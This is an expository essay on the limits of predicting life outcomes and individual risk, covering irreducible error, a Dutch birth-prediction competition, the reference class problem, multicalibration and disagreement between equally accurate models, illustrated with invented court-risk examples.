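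### Irreducible relative to what?

Whether an error is reducible always depends on the information available. Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights with her mother count as irreducible error only because the study didn't record them. Yan and Rahal (2025) object in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that calling such error "irreducible" obscures this.

Suppose that, in the population with risks of 0.1 and 0.5, some unrecorded fact divides the high-risk half into people who will certainly have the outcome and people who certainly won't. The existing data would look the same, and the best R² anyone could get from them would still be 0.19. But if someone recorded the fact, irreducible error would fall from 0.17 to 0.045, and the best possible R² would rise to 0.79.

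Yan and Rahal propose a finer decomposition, which starts from the current prediction and removes one defect at a time:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from better features + gain from a better-measured outcome + gain from a better model + chance

Prediction error can in principle be reduced in three ways, and the error that then remains is chance. The first gain is the change in the prediction when perfectly chosen and measured features replace the recorded ones. The second is the change when the training data contain the true outcome (for example, crimes rather than arrests) instead of an imperfect measure of it. The third is the change when the true relationship between features and outcome replaces the learned model. Nobody can tell when research has exhausted these gains. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know the ceiling on accuracy or how close current models are to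 it.

This dispute is partly about the meaning of "irreducible error", which Lundberg and colleagues define relative to a task, accepting that new features can lower it. The two groups also disagree about how accurate predictions can be expected to be. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be the norm for predictions from long-running surveys, while Yan and Rahal think that life trajectories may one day be "trivial to predict". Yan and Rahal also worry that talk of irreducible error will discourage policies that use better predictions to prevent harm.

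Their argument works well against anyone who infers chance directly from failed predictions. *Unequal Luck*, a preprint on educational inequality, proposes using the variance a regression leaves unexplained as an indirect indicator of luck. But that variance also includes the error from cases like Lola's and Hennessey's. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, takes the similar errors of the Challenge's teams as a sign of an "intrinsic limitation" that no change of algorithm can remove. The teams all had the same features, though, so a missing feature would also have made them miss the same families.

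However, this argument is no reason for optimism, because the unknown limit on accuracy may be low. Yan and Rahal cite life2vec among the approaches that "begin to allow high accuracy", but that model was barely better than an older type of neural network. They also accept that chance matters more over longer periods, since it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than three elections from now. A court deciding a case today has only the features it records, so the limit that affects the defendant is the limit for those features.

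Even this narrower limit is hard to measure. A model's error gives an upper bound on irreducible error, but a useful lower bound requires further assumptions. *As good as it gets?* (Anderson and Bjarnadottir, 2024) assumes that people with similar features should get similar predictions. Its procedure uses everyone's true outcome to find the predictions with the smallest total error under this rule, and treats that error as the minimum for any model. In simulations and on real datasets, the bounds were typically within 10% of the true model's performance, but the method comes with no guarantee. It would probably be of little use for the Challenge, because hardly any two families are similar on thousands of features at once, so the rule would barely constrain the predictions.

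Estimates of a ceiling can also differ widely. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tested several estimators on a task where a model assigns emotions to short texts. On a scale where 1 means the model has reached the ceiling, the same model scored from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator. With real data, the true ceiling is usually unknown, so such estimates can't be checked against it. *BER-PEF* (2026) describes this problem for predictions of people's movements.

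### When more of the same data doesn't help

Machine learning researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that enough data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring it.

The proof uses a simple case with two kinds of people. For the first kind, each person's outcome is a separate fair coin flip. For the second, everyone has the same outcome, which was decided in advance by a single hidden coin flip. All the training data come from the first kind, and the task is to predict the outcome for someone of the second kind. No amount of additional data from the first kind would reduce the uncertainty about that outcome, though one record of the second kind would remove it. The uncertainty comes from not knowing how the hidden coin landed rather than from chance in the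 outcome, since anyone who had seen the coin would predict perfectly.

Courts can end up in a similar position. If a court detains everyone charged with a certain offence, its records can't show how many of them police would have rearrested if they had been released. Ten more years of the same records wouldn't help, but releasing some of these defendants would. The problem remains if the court releases very few. If those released make up one in 10,000 of its records, a sample of 1,000 records probably contains none.

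Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. The last part is learning error in the decomposition above, although more of the same data won't reduce it. Retraining may not reveal it, because Young proves that, under some training procedures, disagreement between models shrinks to zero while the uncertainty stays just as large.

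### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested many of these explanations on one outcome. Researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Yan and Rahal are among the paper's many co-authors.

In the first phase, 147 participants in 41 teams used a long-running survey with more than 30,000 variables. The outcome was known for only 1,382 people, of whom 987 were available for training. In the second phase, 12 teams used government registers covering about six million people, which recorded their income, jobs, homes, education, relatives, neighbours and colleagues. The teams trained their models on about four million of these people.

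| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
| Base rate | 15% | 22% |
| Best F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| R² of the best model | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| AUC of the best model | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Part of the difference in F1 between the survey and register models comes from the base rates. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for them, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.69), so its lead on that measure is uncertain. A comparison on the same people is more convincing, with a mean squared error of 0.09 for the survey model and 0.12 for the register model.

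The survey's main advantage was its questions about whether and when people hoped to have a child. A regression on those answers alone had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted survey models did better. Without the answers, the best model's F1 dropped from 0.76 to 0.65. This is a real example of Yan and Rahal's point, because some of the error that no method could remove from predictions based on the registers would have gone away if someone had asked people about their plans.

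Liu and colleagues suggest that conventional methods may predict poorly because they discard the order of events in a life. The Dutch competition included two models designed to use that order, a transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model. Each had an F1 of 0.57, and both lost to an ordinary ensemble of decision trees with about 100 hand-picked variables. The language model's team reported that most of the model's performance came from a decision-tree prediction included in its input text. But the submissions date from 2024, and the language model had only 8 billion parameters and was given about three pages of text per person, so the competition doesn't show what today's much stronger models could do with the full registers.

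To test whether training on more people would help, Sivak and colleagues plotted learning curves, which show how a model's score changes as its training sample grows. The gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people for the best register model and small beyond about 1,000 for the best survey model. A flat curve means that adding similar people with the same features would do little for that model. Learning error could still remain, because a more flexible model might keep improving, and the curve doesn't show what new features would add.

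One result suggests that more data can improve predictions even when the sample is already very large. Adding a register model's predictions to the survey model didn't help when the register model had trained on 500,000 people, but raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.65 when it had trained on all four million. With the registers' additional variables, F1 rose to 0.68. The test sample had only 395 people, though, so gains this small could be due to chance.

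The best register model also identified births early in the three-year period more often than later ones, as we would expect if events after 2020 cause some of the error.

### A ceiling from the biology of conception

Unusually, Sivak and colleagues estimated chance from medical research instead of inferring it from the models' failures. They simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, wanting a child within three years, and chance determine who has a child. Everyone who has a partner and wants a child starts trying immediately and doesn't stop. Each month, they conceive with a probability that depends on their age and on a fertility level that the simulation assigns at random. Whether a pregnancy ends in a birth is also random. People without a partner have no children, and people who have a partner but don't want a child have one only if contraception fails.

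The researchers then trained a simple regression to predict the simulated people's outcomes. Since the regression had every relevant feature, its errors came only from the simulated chance. Its F1, the estimated ceiling, was 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers.

The width of these ranges comes from a single assumption about how many births result from contraceptive failure. An estimated 17% of births in the Netherlands are unplanned, but nobody knows how many of those are due to contraceptive failure. The higher figures assume that failures cause 1% of all births, and the lower ones assume 17%. The simulation assigns these births at random, so the regression fails to predict nearly all of them, and its recall in the survey version falls from 98% to 83%. Precision stays at 91% because about one in eleven people predicted to have a child don't have one in time.

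The best real survey model also had a precision of 91%, so it fell short of the ceiling only in recall. It found 66% of the people who had a child, compared with 83% to 98% at the ceiling. Measured by F1, the simulated chance accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of the gap between that model and perfect prediction. This is a rough estimate, because F1 doesn't split into additive parts as squared error does. The survey sample is also so small that the 95% intervals for the F1 of the model (0.68 to 0.83) and of the ceiling (0.81 to 0.92) overlap if failures cause 17% of births.

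For the registers, the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain. Chance in conception and pregnancy, as simulated, is therefore not the only reason the models fell short, but this doesn't show that better data or methods could close the gap. The simulation leaves out the fact that people separate, meet new partners, fall ill, lose jobs and change their minds within three years. Better features might make some of these events predictable, but not others.

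The estimated ceiling could be too high or too low. Sivak and colleagues think it is probably too high, because they assumed that couples conceive fairly easily, never delay and never change their plans. But genetic or health data might predict some of the variation in fertility that their simulation treats as chance. They doubt that anyone will ever have all the data this would require, such as measurements of each monthly cycle, and regard much of the variation as irreducible in practice, even if it isn't in principle.

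A similar estimate for rearrest or eviction would be much harder to make. Medical researchers have measured how often couples of a given age conceive in a given month, but it is hard to imagine a comparable figure for how often people are arrested because they happened to meet a police officer. A court can still compare methods, plot a learning curve and try new features. If none of these leads to better predictions, the court has good evidence about the limits of the data it holds, but much weaker evidence about whether data it has never collected would help.

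## Does a single person have a true risk?

Both the limit on accuracy and the risk a court assigns to a defendant depend on which features the court records. Suppose a court has records of 1,000 past defendants (the numbers are invented), and a new defendant, Marcus, is 22 and has no earlier convictions. Police rearrested 220 of the 400 past defendants under 25 (55%) and 125 of the 500 with no earlier convictions (25%). If the threshold for high risk is 50%, Marcus is high-risk when the court compares him with defendants under 25 and low-risk when it compares him with defendants who had no earlier convictions.

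When a court bases its estimate of a person's risk on how often an outcome occurs in a group, philosophers call that group a reference class. The difficulty of choosing the group is the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces the problem to John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that every individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

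We can compare Marcus only with past defendants who share more of his features, but each feature we add leaves fewer people, which makes the rearrest frequency less reliable. There is no general rule for where to stop. Police rearrested 38 of the 100 past defendants who match him on both features. Only three of those 100 were also charged with car theft, as Marcus is, and police rearrested two of them. None of the three had a part-time job, as he does.

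*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a well-known puzzle about 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33, depending on whether we class him as an attendee, a scout or a Canadian. In this version, though, Alfred must have paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 people who paid unless one person was in both groups. Each of the three frequencies is correct for its class, but the probability that Alfred didn't pay is 0.

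Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every interpretation of probability faces a version of this problem, unless the interpretation is too uninformative to guide decisions. People often think it affects only those who define probability as frequency, but it also affects philosophers who define probability as a person's degree of belief. If they allow any consistent set of beliefs, one judge can put Marcus's risk at 5% and another at 95%, and neither has made a mistake. If they require beliefs to match observed frequencies, the judges need to know which group's frequencies to use.

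### From the group to the individual

In *On Individual Risk* (2018), the statistician Philip Dawid examines two ways of assigning a risk to a single person. The first takes the frequency of an outcome in a group and applies it to a member. If probability means frequency, this is legitimate only when the members are identical in every relevant respect, which people never are.

If probability is a degree of belief, a weaker condition called exchangeability is enough. A judge regards defendants as exchangeable if shuffling their names in any pattern of rearrests would not change the probability the judge gives that pattern. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone who regards an endless sequence of cases as exchangeable must expect the frequency of the outcome to settle at some value. Someone who learned that value should use it as the probability for each case. A judge can therefore use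 a group frequency as Marcus's risk, but only if the judge knows nothing relevant that distinguishes him from the rest of the group, such as that he has just lost his job.

Exchangeability can also justify more than one risk for the same person. In Dawid's example, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose he has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of other students fail statistics. Someone who can't tell hard exams from easy ones can put his risk at 10%, and someone who can't tell strong students from weak ones can put it at 40%. Neither number uses all the records, which are evidence both that Karl is a good student and that statistics is a hard exam.

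Dawid objects to defining Karl's true risk as his long-run failure rate over repeated attempts at the statistics exam, because the attempts may influence each other. If success breeds confidence and failure destroys it, the attempts could work like draws from an urn that starts with one ball for passing and one for failing. Each attempt draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same kind. Karl's chance of failing is then 1/2 on the first attempt, 2/3 after one failure and 3/4 after two. His failure rate will eventually settle, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Two students with identical prospects could end up failing 10% and 90% of the time by luck alone. In this case the long-run rate depends on how Karl's earlier attempts turned out, so it can't be the risk he had at the start. Dawid sees a parallel in criminal careers, where each new offence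 may make the next more likely.

Dawid finds no clear reason to expect that the frequency would settle if we kept adding facts about the person, and little evidence that it would. Evidence would be hard to get, because the group of people who match those facts shrinks until it contains only the person in question.

People often take a group frequency as their own risk. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave carriers of certain mutations a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70. Such a figure can be very useful to a patient, but it describes carriers as a group. Jolie added that the risk differs for each woman.

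### From the individual to the group

Dawid's second approach starts with a probability for each individual, from whatever source, and checks these probabilities against what happens in groups. Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated, since it rains on half of all days. But on odd-numbered days alone, it rains either always or never, while the average forecast is still 50%. Dawid therefore requires the average forecast to match the frequency of rain in every subset of days that the forecaster could pick out using the available information, such as all Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

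If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this requirement, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the days go by. The requirement therefore allows essentially only one set of forecasts, even though the proof doesn't assume that any day has a true probability of rain.

It still doesn't give Marcus a true risk. The forecasts only have to agree in the limit, so a forecaster could change the numbers for the first thousand people arbitrarily and still meet the requirement. The right forecasts also depend on the information available, as irreducible error does. If an unrecorded fact decides the outcome, the correct forecast can be 0.5 for a court that doesn't know the fact and is 0 or 1 for a court that does.

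No method of calculation can guarantee forecasts that meet the requirement either. For any forecasting program, there is a possible sequence of weather in which it rains on every day the program puts the chance of rain below 50% and stays dry on every other day. The program is then badly wrong about at least one of these two subsets of days.

These difficulties matter less when very little information is available. If a court knows only which of a violence-risk tool's nine categories each offender is in, the right forecast for each offender is the reoffending rate in their category.

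Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks, but doesn't want to abandon the idea. To assess Cain, a prisoner who may get parole, Dawid would consider everything known about Cain and other prisoners, then name the odds at which to bet that Cain will commit a violent act. Other people have reason to trust the number if the same assessor's earlier forecasts matched the frequencies in suitable groups. More detailed information could make the forecasts more informative but makes them harder to get right, so Dawid thinks a court might sensibly restrict itself to a few simple features.

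### A coin tossed every day, or before the start of time

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) uses an example about rain to show why outcomes can't reveal a true risk. In one world, every day has a 1/2 probability of rain. In another, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability is either 0 or 1. Any particular sequence of ten wet and dry days has a probability of 1/1,024 in both worlds. The same holds for longer sequences, so no weather record is evidence for one world over the other.

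If a day could happen twice, we could easily tell the worlds apart. A repeated day would always have the same weather in the second world, while in the first its weather would change half the time. But no day happens twice, and neither do the next two years of Marcus's life. Following him for another two years wouldn't help, because those would be different years, and the first two might have changed him, just as failing an exam might change Karl.

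The same applies to the invented town where every defendant has a 60% chance of rearrest. Its records would look the same if a lottery at birth had instead given each defendant a 60% chance of being certain to be rearrested and a 40% chance of rearrest being impossible.

Data can still refute a claim about individual risks. If somebody found a way to predict rain with a lower squared error than a constant forecast of 1/2, we would have to conclude that 1/2 was not the true probability for every day. But as Roth and colleagues emphasise, a model that nobody has yet refuted need not be true.

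### Why multicalibration leaves many models standing

No developer can check forecasts on every possible subset. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a practical version of Dawid's requirement. Developers choose a list of reference classes, which may overlap, and a small tolerance ε. A model with scores f(x) is multicalibrated for outcomes y if, for every class S on the list,

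|average of f(x) in S − average of y in S| ≤ ε

Roth and Tolbert explain how to achieve this for any list of classes that are large enough to measure. One starts with any model, finds a class whose average score is wrong, adds the difference to every score in that class, and repeats. If the class is a share μ of the population and its average is wrong by d, the correction lowers the mean squared error by μd². For example, correcting a 10-point error in a tenth of the population lowers it by 0.001. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end.

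However, very different models can be multicalibrated for the same list. Marcus's court could have either of these two:

| Past defendants | Number | Rearrested | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, no earlier conviction | 100 | 38 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Under 25, earlier conviction | 300 | 182 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 25 or over, no earlier conviction | 400 | 87 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
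| 25 or over, earlier conviction | 200 | 93 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Both models match the observed frequency exactly among all defendants, among those under 25, and among those with no earlier conviction. But model A assigns Marcus a risk of 25%, the rate for defendants with no earlier conviction, and model B assigns him 55%, the rate for those under 25. Choosing between the models means choosing which group's rate to apply to him, which is the reference class problem again.

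Adding the 100 young first-time defendants to the list would rule out both models, since 38% of that class were rearrested. But two new models could match all four classes and still disagree about young first-time defendants charged with car theft. Only a list with a class for every possible combination of features would rule out all disagreement, and the court would need many records of each combination. Roth and colleagues also describe a procedure that uses the disagreement between two models to improve at least one of them, but it guarantees agreement only about most people, so the models may still disagree about Marcus.

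### The margin of error for one offender

Forensic psychologists and statisticians have argued about whether a risk estimate for a single offender has its own margin of error. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, calculated 95% confidence intervals for two popular tools that estimate the risk of violence. The intervals were wide for groups, and so much wider for individuals that the researchers considered individual estimates practically meaningless.

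They explained their method with a card game, in a passage that Dawid quotes. A player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise, so the chance of winning is 75%. The 95% interval for the player's success rate is 74% to 76% over 10,000 deals, 66% to 82% over 100 deals, and supposedly 12% to 99% for a single deal.

The last interval comes from misusing the formula, which estimates an unknown proportion from the results of n trials. Hart and colleagues set n to 1 and the observed proportion to 0.75, but the observed proportion in a single deal can only be 0 or 1. The player's chance of winning is also known, since anyone can count the diamonds in the deck. Only the result of the deal is uncertain, and the 75% already expresses that uncertainty.

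Dawid therefore rejects the argument. He also replied to Hart and colleagues in a 2015 commentary with Peter Imrey. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, likewise defends using group data in individual cases. These critics are right about the statistics. A typical report from one tool gives a 26% likelihood that a person will commit a violent act, with a range of 20% to 32%. That is about as precise as an estimate from following 200 people with the same result. The range shows how well the developers know the frequency in that group, and there is no reason for it to widen when a court applies the frequency to one member.

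But such a range assumes a particular reference class, and a different class can give a very different estimate. Stern describes a study that applied two models to 11,320 patients in intensive care. The models were similarly well calibrated and ranked patients by their risk of death about equally well. Their average predictions differed by only one percentage point, but for 19.8% of patients the two predictions were more than 20 points apart. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and had only three in common, so much of the difference probably came from the choice of features rather than from model arbitrariness. A doctor who saw only one model's estimate, with a narrow range around it, would not have known that the other model gave a very different estimate.

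In Stern's example, three of six patients have the outcome. A model splits the six into a high-risk half, where two of three have it, and a low-risk half, where one of three does. There are nine ways to make this split, all equally accurate and equally well calibrated, and every patient is high-risk in some of them and low-risk in others.

### Probabilities as predictions of a model

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Such a method reduces a situation to a few facts and then turns those facts into a number. Even a casino's roulette odds come from a method that assumes the wheel is perfectly symmetrical. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used more facts and predicted the results better.

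On this view, the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". There is no fact about whether 25% or 55% is Marcus's real risk, because each number comes from a different method. Jolie could call 87% her risk, as long as she understood that another method might have given another number. A user should pick a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to that user. Höltgen proves that this calibration makes predictions useful. If a court releases 100 defendants with scores of 0.25, and the scores are calibrated on that set, the court can expect 25 rearrests. If each rearrest does the same harm, the court can also predict the total harm without knowing which defendants will cause it.

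This explains well why probabilities are useful to an institution with many cases, but it doesn't solve the court's problem with Marcus. Suppose the sets that matter to the court are all defendants, those under 25 and those with no earlier conviction. Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated on all three. Model A's mean squared error is 0.0025 lower, but with 1,000 records a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The court no longer has to ask which score is true, but it still has to decide which one to act on. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a related objection to Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan argues that Fuller misidentified the issue and so couldn't solve it.

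Marcus's interests also differ from the court's, because he cares about his own case and the court cares about totals over thousands. Höltgen admits that calibration is too much to hope for over a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a treatment for breast cancer, because the set is so small. A method's good record is still some reason to rely on it in a single case, but perhaps a weak one.

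Some philosophers think that at least a few probabilities don't depend on a model. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, derives probabilities from physics as typical long-run frequencies. The probability of heads is one half if almost all the possible physical starting conditions for a long series of coin tosses lead to about half heads. Hubert accepts that this won't account for everything people call a probability, and nobody has derived a rearrest rate from physics. So even if Höltgen's view is wrong about coins, it is probably right that a defendant's risk of rearrest depends on a choice of features and a model, and that somebody has to justify that choice.

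### Fairness criteria that need true risks

Some ideas of fairness presuppose that each person has a true risk, such as the rule that a court should detain a defendant only if the defendant's true risk is at least 0.5. Suppose the court in the town with a 60% rearrest rate detains everybody. If every defendant has a true risk of 0.6, the court has followed the rule. If a lottery at birth decided who would be rearrested, about 40% of the people in its jail have a true risk of 0, and the court has broken the rule by detaining them. No outcome data could distinguish these two cases, so nobody can check whether the court has followed the rule.

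The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork argues that without a definition of individual probability, we don't know what an ideal algorithm should satisfy. Höltgen replies that no ideal algorithm exists, because there are no true probabilities to find and different algorithms suit different goals.

Calibration within groups and error-rate parity can be checked without true risks, since both compare scores or classifications with recorded outcomes. A rule about individuals can also be applied without them if it specifies the information a court may use. For example, it could require defendants with the same listed features to get the same score, and scores to match the observed frequencies in listed groups. An auditor could check both requirements, but somebody would have to choose the features and groups and defend the choice. Dawid suggests that a statute could specify the features, and that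 a defendant could appeal by arguing that the list omits something relevant to the case.

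## Why do equally accurate models disagree about the same person?

Marcus's two risks of 25% and 55% came from invented models, but ordinary training also produces such pairs of models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give a court very different accounts of the same incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of the resulting equations usually fit within 1% of the best one. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error on test data. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 different solutions with about equal error.

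Breiman was worried about explanations. The equations differed on which variables matter, so nobody could safely infer the causes of an outcome from the one that fitted best. But models that differ in this way can still make the same predictions. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, asked how often the predictions conflict. They considered all linear classifiers whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest possible, and defined two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whom at least one of these models classifies differently from the best model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose classification would change if developers replaced the best model with a single one of the others.

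In the Broward County data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Ambiguity could also differ greatly between groups. For predictions of violent rearrest in Broward County, it was 72.9% for Black defendants and 37.2% for White defendants.

These measures describe the worst case. To calculate ambiguity, a program takes each person in turn and searches for the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's classification. Developers who train models in the usual way would find less disagreement. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings to the same data, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. The 44% is therefore the share of people who could point to a nearly equally accurate model that classifies them differently, not the share whose classification would change if the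 court retrained its model.

Using a second criterion to choose between equally accurate models doesn't necessarily leave only one. When Marx and colleagues picked the models with the smallest accuracy gap between Black defendants and others, 102 models were still nearly tied.

Both measures count reversed classifications, so they depend on a threshold. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends them to risk scores by counting the people whose score could change by at least a chosen amount, which might reasonably differ between a doctor and a judge.

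### How errors make room for disagreement

When two models give a person different yes-or-no classifications, exactly one of them is wrong. This limits how often they can disagree. Let e₁ and e₂ be the models' error rates, and let b be the share of people whom both misclassify. Then only the first model is wrong about a share e₁ − b, and only the second about a share e₂ − b. The models disagree about exactly these people, so

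disagreement = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b ≤ e₁ + e₂

Two models that each misclassify 30% of people can disagree about up to 60% of them, while two that each misclassify 5% can disagree about at most 10%. The actual figure depends on how much their errors overlap. If the 30% models' errors were independent, both models would misclassify 9% of people, and they would disagree about 42%. If they misclassified the same people, they would never disagree.

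In the Broward County data, the best linear classifier had an error rate of 32.7%, and the rival that disagreed with it most had an error rate of 33.6%. The two could therefore have disagreed about at most 66% of people, but they disagreed about only 17%. These figures imply that even this rival made about three quarters of the best model's mistakes.

Noisy outcomes allow models to disagree because irreducible error sets a minimum error rate. They also let a model change many classifications with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the outcome occurs in a share p of people with identical features. Reversing the better classification raises their error rate from the smaller of p and 1 − p to the larger, an increase of |2p − 1|. At p = 0.5, the error rate doesn't change. At p = 0.52, it rises by 0.04, so if a quarter of the population had this risk, a model could reverse all their classifications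 and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. At p = 0.95, it rises by 0.9, so reversing the classifications of 1.1% of the population would lose the same one point.

But noise doesn't have to make models disagree. In the invented town where everyone has a 60% chance of rearrest, the models never disagree, even though they are wrong about 40% of people.

Models can also disagree when there is no noise. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features, where each combination of features has 25 people. The outcome occurs in everyone who has exactly one of the two features and in nobody else. A linear classifier can only add up points for the features, so it can't represent "one but not both" and gets at most 75 people right. Four different linear classifiers reach that score, and each misclassifies a different 25 people. Any two of them disagree about 50 people,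 the most possible for two classifiers that each make 25 errors, and every person gets a "yes" from at least one classifier and a "no" from another. All of this error is learning error, caused by restricting the classifiers to linear ones.

### Using a disagreement to improve the models

A borrower whom one model rejects may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out. Much of the literature responds by combining models, according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025). Breiman had already suggested this, since an average over many models can be both more stable and more accurate than any one of them. Roth and colleagues instead use the disagreement to find out which model is wrong. Their procedure needs a tolerance ε for differences between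 scores and a share α of the population about whom the models may still disagree. It has four steps:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
2. Divide them into two sets, according to which model gives the higher score.
3. In each set, compare each model's average score with the observed frequency of the outcome.
4. Choose the set and model for which the size of the set times the squared gap is largest. Add the gap to that model's scores for everyone in the set, and return to step 1.

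Within each set, the two models' average scores are more than ε apart, so the observed frequency must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. The larger set contains at least α/2 of the population. By the same μd² formula as for multicalibration, each correction lowers one model's mean squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8, so the procedure must end. (The published version rounds the corrections, which can halve this gain.)

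We can apply the procedure to the two models of Marcus's court, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, treating the rates in the court's 1,000 records as exact. Models A and B differ by more than 10 points for 300 defendants: the 100 who are under 25 with no earlier conviction, and the 200 who are 25 or over with one. Model B gives all of them the higher score. Its scores for the 300 average 0.55, and model A's average 0.35. Police rearrested 131 of them, or 43.7%. Model B's average is further from that rate, so the procedure subtracts 11.3 points from its scores for all 300.

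Now the models differ by more than 10 points only for the 100 young first-time defendants, whom model A scores at 0.25 and model B at 0.437. Police rearrested 38 of them, so model A is further off this time. The procedure raises its score for them to 0.38 and then stops. Marcus's predicted risks, originally 25% and 55%, are now 38% and about 44%, both below the court's 50% threshold.

Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models can't disagree substantially about many people unless at least one of them can be improved. In their view, predictive multiplicity persists because developers restrict themselves to one kind of model, such as linear rules. A corrected model may be of a different kind. Using it requires running both original models to identify the people they disagree about, so a court that wants a one-page table of points might not accept it.

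The corrections can also cause new errors. Before the procedure, model B's average score was 40%, which matched the rearrest rate among all 1,000 defendants. Afterwards the average is 36.6%, so the model is no longer calibrated for the whole group, even though its squared error is lower. Roth and colleagues address such cases with what they call a contestable model, which comes with a sample of fresh data. Anyone can name a group whose average score they think is wrong, and the model is corrected for that group if the error in the fresh data is large enough. The number of challenges one sample can support grows exponentially with its size.

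### What near agreement doesn't guarantee

The procedure guarantees that the models nearly agree, but not that their predictions are correct. Consider two of the four linear classifiers from the example with 100 people. One predicts "yes" for anyone with at least one feature, and the other only for people who have the second feature but not the first. They disagree about the 50 people who have the first feature, half of whom have the outcome. If we treat "yes" and "no" as scores of 1 and 0, both models are off by 0.5 on average for these people, and the procedure changes both scores to 0.5. The models now agree about everybody, but the recorded features were enough to predict the outcome for each of the 50 with certainty.

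Two models that agree about most people may still disagree about a few. Roth and colleagues imagine two models that agree to within one point for 99% of people, and a man called Kasey who is in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues can't say what Kasey's true risk is, but they argue that an institution can treat people like him differently because there are few of them. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever score is better for them.

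In a system that decides a million cases a year, however, 1% is 10,000 people, and they may be concentrated in one small group. For a group that is a share μ of the population, the procedure guarantees only that the models' average scores differ by at most α/μ + ε. With α and ε both at 1%, the average scores for a group that is 2% of the population could differ by up to 51 percentage points.

The procedure also needs data that neither model was trained on. Roth and colleagues call the amount "remarkably small" because it doesn't depend on how complex the models are. But their theorem requires more than 200 million records for a 95% guarantee that the models will differ by more than 10 points for at most 10% of people. This worst-case figure allows for thousands of corrections. The example above needed two, so far fewer records would probably be enough in practice. A court with a few thousand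 records would have to test the result on further data, because the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

Finally, two scores can be very close and still lead to different decisions if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove that the procedure can even make decisions worse. In one version of their example, half the patients are certainly healthy and half are certainly ill, and a hospital treats anyone with a score above 0.5:

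| | Healthy patients | Ill patients | Mean squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 100% |
| First model, after | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 100% |

The second model's average score of 0.5 matches the share of patients who are ill, but the first model's average of 0.3 doesn't. The procedure therefore adds 0.2 to the first model's scores, after which the two models agree perfectly but are wrong about every patient.

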